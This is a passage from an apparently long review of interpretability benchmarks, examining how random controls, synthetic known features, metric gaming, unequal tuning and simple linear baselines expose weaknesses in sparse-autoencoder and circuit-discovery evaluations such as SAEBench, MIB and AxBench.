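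The completely random SAE did worse than the original on every metric, which counts against the broadest reading of the random-baseline results. On automated interpretability it scored close to the metric's floor of about 0.71. On RAVEL, SCR and TPP, the controls lost nearly everything. (RAVEL fell below 0.50 presumably because a meaningless reconstruction also changes the facts that should have stayed the same.)

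Probing has a real problem, however. Guessing gives 0.50 on k-sparse probing, so the random SAE achieved about two thirds of the original's margin over chance:

(0.744 − 0.5) / (0.858 − 0.5) ≈ 0.68

The larger a dictionary is, the more likely it is to contain a useful latent by luck. Suppose that texts with and without a concept differ, on average, along some direction in the activations. The overlap of a random direction with that difference is roughly normally distributed around zero, and the largest of 16,000 such overlaps will be about four standard deviations from zero. K-sparse probing selects the latents with the largest overlaps. A reported accuracy of 0.74 may therefore be no better than random directions would achieve, just as a model could reach 67% on SNLI without reading the premise.

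### Known features

Controls can establish a baseline score, but they can't show whether a better SAE scores higher. To test that, researchers need SAEs whose quality they know. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, make this possible by giving each of their 16,384 artificial features a random direction in 768 dimensions. The directions can't all be perpendicular because there are more features than dimensions, so the features interfere slightly, as researchers believe they do in language models.

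To generate an activation, the program first decides which features are active:

1. It draws a number for each feature from a normal distribution, with weak correlations between features, and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make a few features common and most of them rare.
2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 family trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, in the way that "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of the same parent can be active.
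3. It gives each active feature a random strength, multiplies the strength by the feature's direction, and adds up the results with a constant offset.

About 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs receive only the sums and have 4,096 latents, because real SAEs are probably also smaller than the set of features they are meant to find. To score an SAE's directions, the benchmark finds the best one-to-one matching between latents and true features and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. To score when latents activate, it computes each latent's F1 score as a detector of its best-matching feature.

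Reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an SAE learns the right feature directions or activates them at the right times. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both at most sparsities despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but did badly on both. Korznikov and colleagues found a larger gap in their own synthetic test, where three of four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Their test is harder, with about 20 active features sharing 100 dimensions, so it probably exaggerates how often such gaps occur.

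Chanin then built synthetic versions of three SAEBench metrics. In k-sparse probing, the probe predicts whether a particular feature is active. In TPP, four sibling features from one tree replace the professions, and in SCR, two features from different trees serve as the intended and the spurious signal. He scored 35 SAEs, from five architectures at seven sparsities, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each metric's ranking and the true one. The table below gives some of the results. The "outside" row uses features that are probably too rare for the SAEs to learn, so its correlations should be near zero.

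| Metric | Latents used or removed | Correlation with directions | Correlation with timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-sparse probing | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| K-sparse probing | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP, outside | 10 | +0.42 | −0.03 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

K-sparse probing passes this test because Chanin counts agreement with either measure as a success, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although the similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When almost every SAE scores near the maximum, the metric can't help developers improve the best ones.

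### Where SCR and TPP fail

Chanin treats removing 10 latents as the standard setting for TPP. In that setting, TPP scores were unrelated to the quality of the directions and tended to be lower when the timing was better. The scores agreed better with quality when the test used features that the SAEs weren't expected to contain. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to mixing between features rather than to how well an SAE separates them.

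SCR looks better at the same setting, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect oracle. Chanin built this oracle "SAE" from the 4,096 most common true features, with exactly the right activations, so no SAE of that size can represent those features better. With 50 or more latents removed, SCR's correlation with true quality was negative, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

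One possible reason is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents. In the oracle, one or two latents carry the whole spurious signal, so when SCR removes ten, the other eight or nine ablations remove something else, perhaps including information that the probe needs. A worse SAE may spread the spurious signal over all ten and so lose less of the other information. This would also explain why the problem grows as SCR removes more latents. Removing 500 is especially drastic here because it is an eighth of the synthetic SAEs' dictionary, but less than 1% of a dictionary with 65,000 latents.

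The failure when many latents are removed also occurs outside synthetic data. Chanin tested four very different SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and with 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell during training for every SAE. TPP fell by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens. With 10 latents removed, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs.

A falling score points to a fault in the metric only if the SAEs were improving, and further training can improve reconstruction while making absorption worse. But scores on k-sparse probing, sae-probes, RAVEL and automated interpretability all improved over the same period, so a fault in SCR and TPP is the more likely explanation. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. The case for this is strong for TPP when few latents are removed, and for both metrics when many are. It is weaker for SCR with 10 or 20 latents removed, because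 SCR still correlated positively with the quality of the directions at those settings. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the synthetic data, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

These failures affect SAEBench's main result, since SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs led. A lead on SCR is weaker evidence if a perfect SAE can score below an ordinary one. Matryoshka SAEs still lead on the other three metrics, and they also do better when compared against the true features in SynthSAEBench, so the conclusion may well be right even though some of the evidence for it was poor.

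### What synthetic features can't settle

SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a single direction and that an activation is a sparse sum of these directions. SAEs are built on the same assumption, so the test favors them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is less informative, because some concepts in language models may occupy several dimensions or lie along curves, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated.

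The audit of the metrics has the same limit. When Chanin made features active more often, k-sparse probing began to track SAE quality even on features outside the dictionary, so its good results on the standard version depend partly on how rare those features are. He couldn't test automated interpretability and RAVEL this way because they need real text.

Evaluations can disagree about which SAE is best even when the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues also ran SynthSAEBench, with their own training settings and a score based on the closest latent to each true feature. Matryoshka SAEs came last of four designs, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found them best of five. The two comparisons share only three designs and match latents to features differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a developer could cite either as a test against known features.

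### How close the parallel is

The parallel with annotation artifacts is closest for k-sparse probing, because in both cases researchers remove what the test is supposed to require and accuracy stays well above chance. The parallel is looser for the random language models, which keep a good deal of real information about the text, and for SAEs with one frozen half, because the other half still learns. A hypothesis-only classifier, by contrast, has no access to the premise, so nobody can argue that it was partly doing the task.

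SAEBench's problems also differ from annotation artifacts in where they arise. Annotation artifacts are in the labelled examples, so NLP researchers could respond by collecting new examples or by testing on those that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. SAEBench's labels for professions and languages may be accurate, but problems can still come from the probe, the dataset or the scoring rule. SCR depends on the probe, and its correlation with the true directions fell from 0.79 to 0.54 when Chanin raised the probe's training batch size from 16 to 64. The dataset can be at fault if a concept such as a document's language is visible in almost every token, so that a random latent easily picks it up. The scoring rule can be at fault if, for example, it removes a fixed number of latents. Replacing the examples would fix only the dataset problem.

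A control run is useful wherever the fault lies, because it shows how much of a score a method can get without the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE also train the three frozen versions on the same data and report the gap on each metric, with several seeds where possible. This roughly quadruples the compute needed for training, and each of their SAEs took about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU. The random SAE in Chanin's audit needs only a threshold to be set, and it was enough to show that the baseline for k-sparse probing was 0.74 rather than 0.50.

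## Are methods being fitted to the metric?

A control shows how high a score can go when nobody is trying to exploit the metric. Developers who compete on a benchmark are trying to raise the score, and Goodhart's law predicts that some of their gains will have little to do with the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. NLP researchers tested this on explanation scores two years before MIB appeared.

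### Better scores for the same explanations

Many explanation methods in NLP highlight the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. The ERASER benchmark scores the highlights by removing words and measuring how the model's confidence changes. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and its confidence falls to 40% without the highlighted words, their comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. For sufficiency, the evaluator keeps only the highlighted words and subtracts the original confidence from the new one. Adding the two scores cancels the original confidence, so the total can't be more than 1.

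Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised these scores without improving the explanations. A review with words missing is easy to recognise, so they trained a second model to distinguish complete reviews, highlighted words and leftover words. They then built a wrapper around the original model. The wrapper returns the original model's answer for a complete review, so the predictions and highlights stay almost the same. It assigns complete confidence to the predicted label when it receives only the highlighted words, and none when it receives only the leftover words.

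The table shows their results on film reviews. Attention, integrated gradients and LIME are established ways of choosing which words to highlight, and the last row shows the results of highlighting words at random.

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Total of both scores | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
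| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random highlights with the wrapper outscored every genuine method without the wrapper. Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on average, because the original model's confidence was already 86% on the highlighted words alone.

Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, a set of metrics meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". EVAL-X trains a separate model on reviews with random words masked, and checks how well it predicts the right label from the highlighted words. The team highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of the label the original model had predicted. The separate model was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model on complete reviews. That drop was just small enough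 for the highlighted words to pass as a genuine explanation. This result is less damaging, because a word like "wonderful" is at least evidence that a review is positive, even if highlighting it reveals nothing about how the model reached its answer.

These deliberate attacks prove that the scores can rise without better explanations, but not that anyone's published method had benefited in this way. Hsia and colleagues don't object to optimising a metric within the rules. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, required real advances in computer vision, and they think a good benchmark should encourage that kind of effort. They object to ERASER and EVAL-X because someone can do well on them without any such advance.

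The wrapper would not work on MIB's circuit track, because entrants upload circuits and the organisers run an unmodified language model. In the causal variable track, however, entrants supply the featurizer, which rewrites the model's activations during the test. This leaves more room for a method to perform computations that the model is supposed to perform itself.

### Engineering better circuits

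The teams in the 2025 shared task knew MIB's metrics when they designed their methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing ways of scoring connections. Their best entry, Hybrid-Ens, averages the scores from three versions of edge attribution patching and from edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections a model doesn't need. To save time, they started edge pruning from the EAP-IG scores instead of from scratch.

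Averaging helps if the methods make different mistakes, since some of the mistakes cancel. On the three model-task combinations the team entered, Hybrid-Ens had an average CPR of 1.83 on the private test, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs. The gain on the public test was similar, from 1.55 to 1.76. For indirect object identification, the private test uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data, so the team can't have gained by fitting particular test sentences. As far as this evidence goes, Hybrid-Ens is legitimate engineering.

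The way the team tuned edge pruning makes the result harder to interpret. They searched over ten settings to minimise CMD − CPR on the validation data. The baseline's CMD was already about 0.03, where 0 is perfect, so almost the only way to improve this objective was to raise CPR, which has no upper limit. CPR did improve, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether their method would do as well on other interpretability benchmarks.

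Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they turned them into a circuit. Besides filtering out connections with an unstable sign, they made two changes:

- They reserved a share of the circuit for helpful connections. With a share of 0.6 and room for 100 connections, the 60 with the highest positive scores go in first. The other 40 places go to the remaining connections with the largest scores in either direction.
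- They replaced the usual step-by-step selection with integer linear programming, which searches for the connected circuit with the highest total score for its size.

The second change produced a small example of Goodhart's law inside the method. In early experiments, integer programming achieved a much higher total score than step-by-step selection, but its circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores don't match the connections' true importance closely enough for better optimisation to help much.

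The team chose a different combination for each metric. For CMD they used integer programming with a reserved share, and for CPR they used integer programming with sign filtering. They then compared each combination with step-by-step selection on six model-task pairs. The table gives the averages.

| Metric | Validation, baseline | Validation, new method | Public test, baseline | Public test, new method |
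|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR (higher is better) | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.54 | 2.56 |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.077 |

Nikankin and colleagues chose the combinations using the validation data, where each metric improved by 5–6%. On the public test, CPR improved by only 1% and CMD got slightly worse, although the new methods still won four of the six comparisons on each metric. Gains normally shrink somewhat when researchers pick the best of several variants, especially when one of the validation sets has only 50 questions. The reserved share probably contributed little to the shrinkage. It was chosen separately for each model and task, but the nine values tried never produced more than three different scores.

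Sign filtering is a clearer case of fitting the scoring rule. For indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it raised CPR on the validation data from 2.26 to 2.62 but worsened CMD from 0.025 to 0.285. Used alone, it worsened CMD on four of the six combinations. This also counts against the organisers' suggestion that removing unstable connections makes a circuit behave more like the whole model. Nikankin and colleagues report these results openly, and using different methods for different goals is reasonable. But their improvements on CPR and CMD come from two different methods, so they are not evidence that either method finds better circuits in general.

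A third entry did well mainly on the field's most familiar example. Brunello and colleagues (2025) scored whole paths from the model's input to its output instead of single connections. For indirect object identification, Arad and colleagues report a CMD of 0.02 for this method in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen, where random circuits score 0.72. Researchers have studied this task in GPT-2 Small more than almost any other, so their methods may have come to suit it, but results from one method on two models aren't enough to tell.

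The entries could be checked independently on the model that MIB's designers trained to contain a known circuit, but the organisers' tables give no results on it for any of them. This check matters because a method can do well on CMD and still do badly on the known circuit. Edge activation patching, a baseline that measures the effect of each connection exactly, had an excellent CMD of 0.02 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. On the known circuit, its AUROC was 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow.

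### Circuits that outperform the model

For indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20, although the complete model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. In the earlier example with Ann and Tom, m was 3 for the complete model and −3 for the empty circuit. A circuit with a faithfulness of 3.2 would have:

m = −3 + 3.2 × 6 = 16.2

These scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. A difference of 3 makes "Ann" about 20 times as likely as "Tom", while a difference of 16.2 makes it about 11 million times as likely.

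The extra confidence comes from leaving out components that push against the right answer, such as the negative name movers that researchers found in GPT-2 Small on this task. When a component is left out, MIB replaces its output with its output from the counterfactual sentence, where "Tom" is the right answer. That output should push against "Tom", which helps "Ann" more than just removing the component's output would.

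A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the helpful parts of the network add p to m, the unhelpful parts subtract n, and both contributions change sign on the counterfactual sentence. The complete model then has m = p − n, the empty circuit has m = −(p − n), and a circuit made of all the helpful parts has m = p + n. Its faithfulness is:

f = ((p + n) + (p − n)) / (2(p − n)) = p / (p − n)

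For this to be 3.2, the unhelpful parts must cancel about 69% of what the helpful parts contribute. In real networks, contributions don't simply add, because later layers respond to earlier ones. Still, a very high CPR may mean that the model has parts that strongly oppose each other and that the circuit leaves out the unhelpful ones. Such a circuit is useful for finding which parts support the right answer, but it is a poor description of how the model arrives at its actual, much less confident output.

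*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) had already noted this trade-off. Choosing the connections with the highest signed scores gives a circuit that performs better, but it leaves out important connections that hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues keep CPR and CMD separate partly because some studies had mixed the two goals. Those studies looked for every component with a strong effect, helpful or harmful, but then judged the circuit by how well it performed.

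The separation is easy to miss in the results, because EAP-IG-inputs also has a CMD of 0.04 on the same task in Gemma. No single set of circuits could have both scores, since:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk ≥ ∫₀¹ (f(C_k) − 1) dk = CPR − 1

Circuits with a CPR of 3.20 must therefore have a CMD of at least 2.20. EAP-IG-inputs does well on both metrics only because MIB uses its scores to build one set of circuits for CPR and another for CMD, so a method near the top of both rankings hasn't found one set of circuits that both outperforms the model and matches it.

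The figure of 3.20 is also hard to reproduce. When Nikankin and colleagues ran their EAP-IG baseline on the public test, it scored 5.62. Their new method scored 5.45 in the same evaluation, but their entry scored 3.01 on the private test. Gaps this large probably come from differences in how people built or scored the circuits, and they are much larger than most reported improvements.

A team can score far above 1 on CPR without cheating, because CPR rewards keeping only the helpful connections. But the evidence shows that developers choose methods to suit the scoring rule. With CPR, this can lead to winning circuits that behave less and less like the model they came from.

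### When the featurizer can learn the answer

In the causal variable track, a featurizer might compute the variable on its own instead of finding it in the language model. Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) submitted two extensions of DAS, which normally learns a linear change of coordinates. The simpler version passes the features through tanh, a function that compresses large values. The more flexible version adds a small neural network that can combine features in more complicated ways. On RAVEL in Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler version beat DAS by 9 to 12 points, and the flexible version always scored within a point of the simpler one.

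Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that interchange interventions lose their meaning if the featurizer can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task can then match any neural network perfectly under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
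- At every layer, some activation would make the network produce any given output.
- The network is large enough to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted featurizer can act as a lookup table. In the earlier test with 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, copying the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. Each sum produces a different activation, so the featurizer can identify both sums, compute that the answer should be 32, and insert an activation that makes the model output 32. The test succeeds even if the model never represents a carry, because the featurizer did the calculation.

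Sutter and colleagues replaced the linear map in DAS with an invertible neural network. They first tested this on a small network that takes two pairs of items and judges whether both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the third layer seemed to represent the intermediate comparisons much less clearly than earlier layers did, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even when the small network had random weights.

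They then tested the hypothesis that Pythia language models have a variable for the order of the names in indirect object identification. A non-linear map achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also aligned the hypothesized algorithm, less accurately, with trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, a linear map's accuracy followed the model's ability at the task more closely than the non-linear map's did.

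Even if a perfect map exists, training may not find one that works on new data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map failed on the new names. Even their non-linear maps stayed near 50% when the supposed algorithm had to store a complete copy of one input, a result the researchers attribute to the maps' limited size. Linear maps aren't entirely reliable either, because they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

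This work is consistent with the suspicion that Hirlimann's entries used their extra capacity to learn the answer, but it doesn't confirm it, and some of the published results suggest otherwise. If capacity explained the gains, the more flexible featurizer should probably have gained more than the simpler one, and it didn't. The simpler one also did no better than DAS on the carry in addition (53% against 54%), even though a carry is easy to compute from the two numbers.

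According to Arad and colleagues, the flexible version uses its extra network only during training. If the final test uses an ordinary linear featurizer, the extra network may have helped DAS find better directions, but it can't supply answers during the test. The gain on RAVEL would then be legitimate engineering. Arad and colleagues still cite Sutter's result and call for more controls to establish that the concept is in the language model and that the featurizer hasn't learned it independently.

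### Controls for added capacity

Researchers who used probes faced the same problem several years earlier. A powerful probe may learn a task from its training examples instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on labels assigned to words at random. "Dog" might always have label 3 and "run" label 7, for no linguistic reason. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They called the difference selectivity:

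selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels provides weak evidence about the model, because the probe is good at memorising. A probe that scores 95% and 60% is more convincing, despite its lower accuracy on parts of speech. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate about how powerful a probe should be was never settled, and that their result reopens it for causal methods. Arora and colleagues (2024) have already applied control tasks to interventions on language models.

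For RAVEL, a developer could assign each city a random country and train each featurizer to make the model answer accordingly after an intervention. If the tanh version learned these false facts much better than DAS did, its lead on the real ones would be suspect. Training both featurizers on a copy of Llama with random weights would test the same thing. Sutter's experiment with new names suggests a third check, keeping some cities out of the training data. If DAS held its accuracy on those cities while the tanh version lost its 12-point lead on countries, that lead would have come from using the extra capacity to fit the training cities.

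## Do the gains survive strong baselines?

A new method's lead can hold up across new seeds, new tasks and controls and still come from unequal tuning. Developers usually spend months adjusting a new method but may run the older one only once, with its published settings. Researchers in several branches of machine learning have repeated such comparisons after tuning the older method as thoroughly as the new one, and since 2025 others have compared sparse autoencoders with well-tuned simple methods.

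### Unequal tuning

Before training a network, a developer has to choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Suppose that two methods are equally good, and that the score of each varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of σ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score from n randomly chosen settings is:

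mean + c × σ, with c = 0 for n = 1, c ≈ 1.54 for n = 10 and c ≈ 2.51 for n = 100

If the standard deviation of scores across settings is 2 points, a developer who tries 100 settings for the new method and one for the old can expect a lead of about 5 points. Repeating the runs with new seeds won't remove this lead, because the chosen settings really are better. The lead disappears only when someone tunes the old method too.

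Published settings are better than a random choice, but they were chosen for particular data. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) measured how much this matters. They compared the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time, with two newer designs that had better published scores: the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which came from an automated search over thousands of candidates. An automatic tuner adjusted the same six settings for every design, plus a seventh for deeper LSTMs, and the networks had equal numbers of parameters.

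They measured perplexity, e^H, where H is the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. The table shows results on the Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters.

| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
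| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimate that a gap of 1.0 is reliable, so its lead over both rivals is unlikely to be noise. Tuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points and the RHN by only 3.2, probably because the RHN's inventors had already tuned it extensively, which is hard to avoid while developing a model. On a second collection, Wikitext-2, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with the best settings for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2. Reusing the Penn Treebank settings made the score about ten points worse, more than twice the largest gap between the tuned designs in the table.

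Although strong baselines remove false gains, new designs can still produce real gains that survive them. On a third dataset, the tuned networks fell slightly short of the published record, probably because they trained for only about a tenth as long. Transformers also soon replaced all three designs in most language models.

### The same check on image models

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The team gave every version the same architecture, tried 100 random settings per version on each of four datasets, and then retrained the best model 50 times with new seeds. Most versions reached similar scores, and the team found no evidence that any consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper.

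Lucic and colleagues' own results slightly favor the newer versions. One of them, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average than the original on all four datasets, although the gap was clear on only two. On photographs of faces, it scored 41.3 and the original scored 55.0 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. More generally, they found that a weaker version with a large tuning budget can beat a better one with a small budget. They recommend reporting the range of scores that a given budget produces, because the single best score partly reflects how long the developers searched. *StudioGAN* (2022), a later benchmark and software library for GANs, still lists practices that lead to unfair comparisons, though it also reports real differences between leading models.

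In metric learning, where a network learns to place similar images close together, papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found several sources of these gains that had nothing to do with the proposed methods. A widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50 while its competitors used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 found a correct nearest neighbour more often than GoogleNet, by 7.6 to 9.6 percentage points on three standard datasets. The code for a 2019 paper contained a trick that added two points on one dataset, which the paper didn't mention. For most papers, researchers also had no validation set and tuned their methods directly on the test data.

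Musgrave and colleagues gave all methods the same network and tuned each by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to compare settings. Most methods performed similarly, and they called the improvement over the years "marginal at best".

### SAEs against ordinary probes

If SAE latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe built on a few latents should have an advantage when training data is scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the activation at the last token. For the SAE probe, they selected 16 or 128 latents the same way SAEBench's k-sparse probing does and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on them.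 The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the whole activation. They tried ten hyperparameter settings for each method.

They also avoided the common mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data. In their "quiver of arrows" procedure, a simulated researcher picks the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and only then looks at its test score. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

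Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder in four ways:

- Data scarcity: they trained on as few as two examples.
- Class imbalance: one class made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
- Label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- Covariate shift: the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language or named cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

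Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance under scarcity, imbalance or label noise, and they often did worse under covariate shift. A latent for the phrase "living room" shows why. It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts because it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

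The team chose the layer on which the baselines did best, which may have hurt the SAEs, but they also chose the SAEs' sparsity using average test scores, which helped the SAEs. Neither choice is likely to explain a result that holds across so many datasets, and the core findings also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, on a task directly relevant to safety. Ordinary linear probes beat SAE-based probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research partly for this reason.

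### When the baseline improves

An earlier experiment at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used a single dataset and took the maximum of each latent over all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni's probes used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team tried the maximum on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the baseline far more often, but they now used the whole text while the baseline still used only the last token. The Anthropic experiment had given its baseline the maximum of each neuron, which works poorly because single neurons rarely have a clear meaning.

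A better baseline learns which tokens to read. If x_t is the activation at token t, its score for a text is:

Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

The learned vector q sets how much weight each token gets, and v extracts the concept from the token. The table shows how often the SAE probe won.

| SAE probe reads | Baselines read | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
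| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Last token, or all tokens weighted by q | 8.7% |

Someone who stopped at the second row could have reported a ninefold improvement. More than half of that improvement disappeared once the baseline had access to the same text. Kantamneni's team mention a later paper that reports SAE probes beating baselines on safety-related datasets, but that paper also compared probes that used every token with baselines that used only one.

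In SAEBench, by contrast, every SAE beat the roughly 0.65 accuracy of a probe on the same number of raw neurons. The two findings are compatible because the baselines test different things. The comparison with a few neurons tests whether latents are better than neurons to examine one at a time, which matters to someone who wants to read a model's activations. Someone who has labels and wants a detector needs the comparison with unrestricted logistic regression to decide whether to use an SAE at all.

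Neurons are also a fairly easy baseline to beat on this metric. Random SAEs scored above chance by luck, and a dictionary of 65,000 latents has more chances of a high score by luck than the 2,304 neurons in a Gemma-2-2B activation.

SAEBench's sae-probes metric, the most reliable of those Chanin audited, uses Kantamneni's datasets but still scores only probes on a few latents. An SAE could get the top score on sae-probes and still fall far short of an ordinary probe, so datasets that revealed a general weakness of SAEs are now used to rank SAEs against one another. Developers could fix this with little effort by reporting the accuracy of logistic regression on the same datasets next to their own results.

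### Steering and detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares SAEs with simple methods at detecting whether a text contains a concept and at steering a model to work the concept into its answers. The concepts, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma models, come from automatic descriptions of published SAEs' latents. For each concept, GPT-4o mini helped produce 144 labelled training examples for less than one cent in total.

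For steering, a language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three ratings makes the overall score 0. This matters because pushing harder on a direction makes the concept more prominent but makes the model worse at following instructions. For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues chose the strength using five instructions and tested it on five others.

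The table gives some of the averages. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 is a new method from the AxBench team that learns one direction for both tasks. The bag-of-words baseline uses only information about which words a text contains, not the model's activations.

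| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Most of the SAEs' deficit on detection came from the descriptions of their latents. Using the labelled examples to pick the best latent for each concept raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still no better than counting words. The high score for word counts also shows that texts written to include a concept are easy to recognise by their vocabulary, so this half of AxBench provides little evidence about what any method has found inside the model.

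The steering results are harder to explain away. SAEs lost to difference-in-means, which needs only two averages and a subtraction. But they beat linear probes, so the paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, is true of only some simple baselines. Choosing latents with labelled examples didn't help, so a latent can detect a concept well and still be a poor way to produce it. ReFT-r1's lead over the other fixed directions deserves some caution because its inventors also designed the benchmark, although they tuned every method separately.

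Prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is the right comparison when the goal is to make a model talk about baseball. Difference-in-means is more informative for testing whether a latent represents baseball, because it intervenes on the activations, as steering with the latent does.

### Choosing better latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, reply that researchers have been steering with the wrong latents. A latent's effect on the output can differ from what activates it, so they proposed an "output score" to measure that effect. They report that discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

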